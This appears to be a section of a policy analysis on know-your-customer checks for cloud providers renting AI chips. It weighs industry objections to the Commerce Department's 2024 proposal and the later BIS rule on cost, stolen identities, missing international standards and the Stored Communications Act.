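Fear of punishment may also affect cloud providers differently than banks. A worried bank can file a SAR and keep the customer. The BIS rule has no obvious equivalent, and under it an unresolved red flag can count as knowledge of a violation. A worried provider is therefore more likely to refuse customers than to file too many reports. This would hurt honest firms with complicated ownership, just as banks' caution hurt money transmitters.

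Whether full checks crowd out investigation therefore depends mostly on how many accounts the examination covers. Checking 80 large customers in full should leave plenty of time to investigate them, but checking all 10,000 probably would not.

### The industry's objections

In April 2024, cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the customer checks that the Commerce Department had proposed that January. The proposal would have required identity checks, reports on AI training, internal and outside audits, and government approval of each provider's program, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. It covered a wide range of cloud services and was aimed largely at hackers, so some of the objections apply less to a tenant with 750 AI chips.

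Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that the checks depend on malicious customers telling the truth. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, adds that these customers could use stolen identities, and cites a presidential advisory committee's warning that the rules could enlarge the market for stolen identities.

This objection is strong for hackers, because they may need a server only briefly. Voci cites a finding that intruders took an average of 62 minutes to move beyond the first computer they broke into. A company that wants hundreds of chips for weeks has to deal with the provider for much longer, and a stolen passport is less useful when the provider asks who owns the company.

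Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University, argued that identifying customers would not stop every misuse but was an important first step that could deter some malicious customers. They supported this with reasoning rather than data. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a group of hosting companies and other internet firms, complained that there was "zero substantial evidence" that the proposal would work. Tests with planted customers could provide some of that evidence.

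**It costs too much.** The coalition compared Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check with a 2022 survey of banks, which put a customer review at $500 to $4,500. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software and benefits if manual reviews look expensive. Even so, the choice of customers matters more than the choice of estimate:

| Customers checked | At $39 each | At $500 to $4,500 each |
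|---|---|---|
| Calder's 10,000 accounts | $390,000 | $5 million to $45 million |
| Calder's 80 largest accounts | $3,120 | $40,000 to $360,000 |

Renting 375 H100s for a year costs about $6.6 million at the assumed price, so even the most expensive review would add less than 0.1% to that.

CCIA argued that due diligence "will detract from more effective efforts" on security, much as banks complain that compliance spending crowds out more useful work. It wanted Commerce to rely mainly on programs that detect abuse as it happens. The 2024 proposal would have exempted providers with approved programs from the identity checks, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a version that groups of providers could run together.

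These programs make sense against hackers, whose attacks often look different from ordinary use. They are a poor substitute under the 2026 rule because a restricted company training a model uses chips in the same way as a permitted one, and only its identity makes the rental unlawful.

One objection to using banking as a model, which Voci raises, is that banks work under international standards for identifying customers, while the cloud industry has none. Egan and Heim agree that banking has this advantage and propose an international body for compute. The lack of common standards matters less for tracing owners, since a holding company in the British Virgin Islands is just as opaque to a bank. It matters more for competition, because customers may move to providers in countries with looser rules. For this reason, Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended delaying the AI reporting requirement until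 allies had adopted similar rules. BIS has since reduced the problem by regulating overseas data centers that use American chips, although customers could still turn to providers with other chips.

According to BSA, the software group, contracts and some local laws restrict providers' access to customers' data, and providers cannot see into a reseller's systems. Egan and Heim address the first problem by relying on billing and cluster records. That does not solve the second problem, so resellers would have to agree by contract to identify their own clients.

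Some companies accepted checks in principle. The software group agreed that they could play an important role if the government targeted them at the most capable models. Microsoft had called for such a scheme in 2023. In its 2024 filing, it objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

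The hardest objection to answer may be that the proposed reports on AI training would be illegal. The Stored Communications Act generally bars American cloud providers from giving the government records about their subscribers without a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the type of record. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) and the software group both argued that the reports would violate the Act.

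The same problem could arise when an examiner asks an American provider for customer files. BIS might obtain names and payment details by subpoena, but detailed usage records could require a court order for each customer, which is impractical for a routine visit. The software group suggested that large foreign customers report to the government themselves, so the provider would only have to check that they had done so. Examiners could compare those reports with the provider's list of large accounts, but this would not expose a front company, which would lie about its owner.

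The Act also allows disclosure with the customer's consent. Providers could make consent to examination a condition of renting more than a set number of chips, and the government could require that term. Otherwise Congress would have to write an exception.
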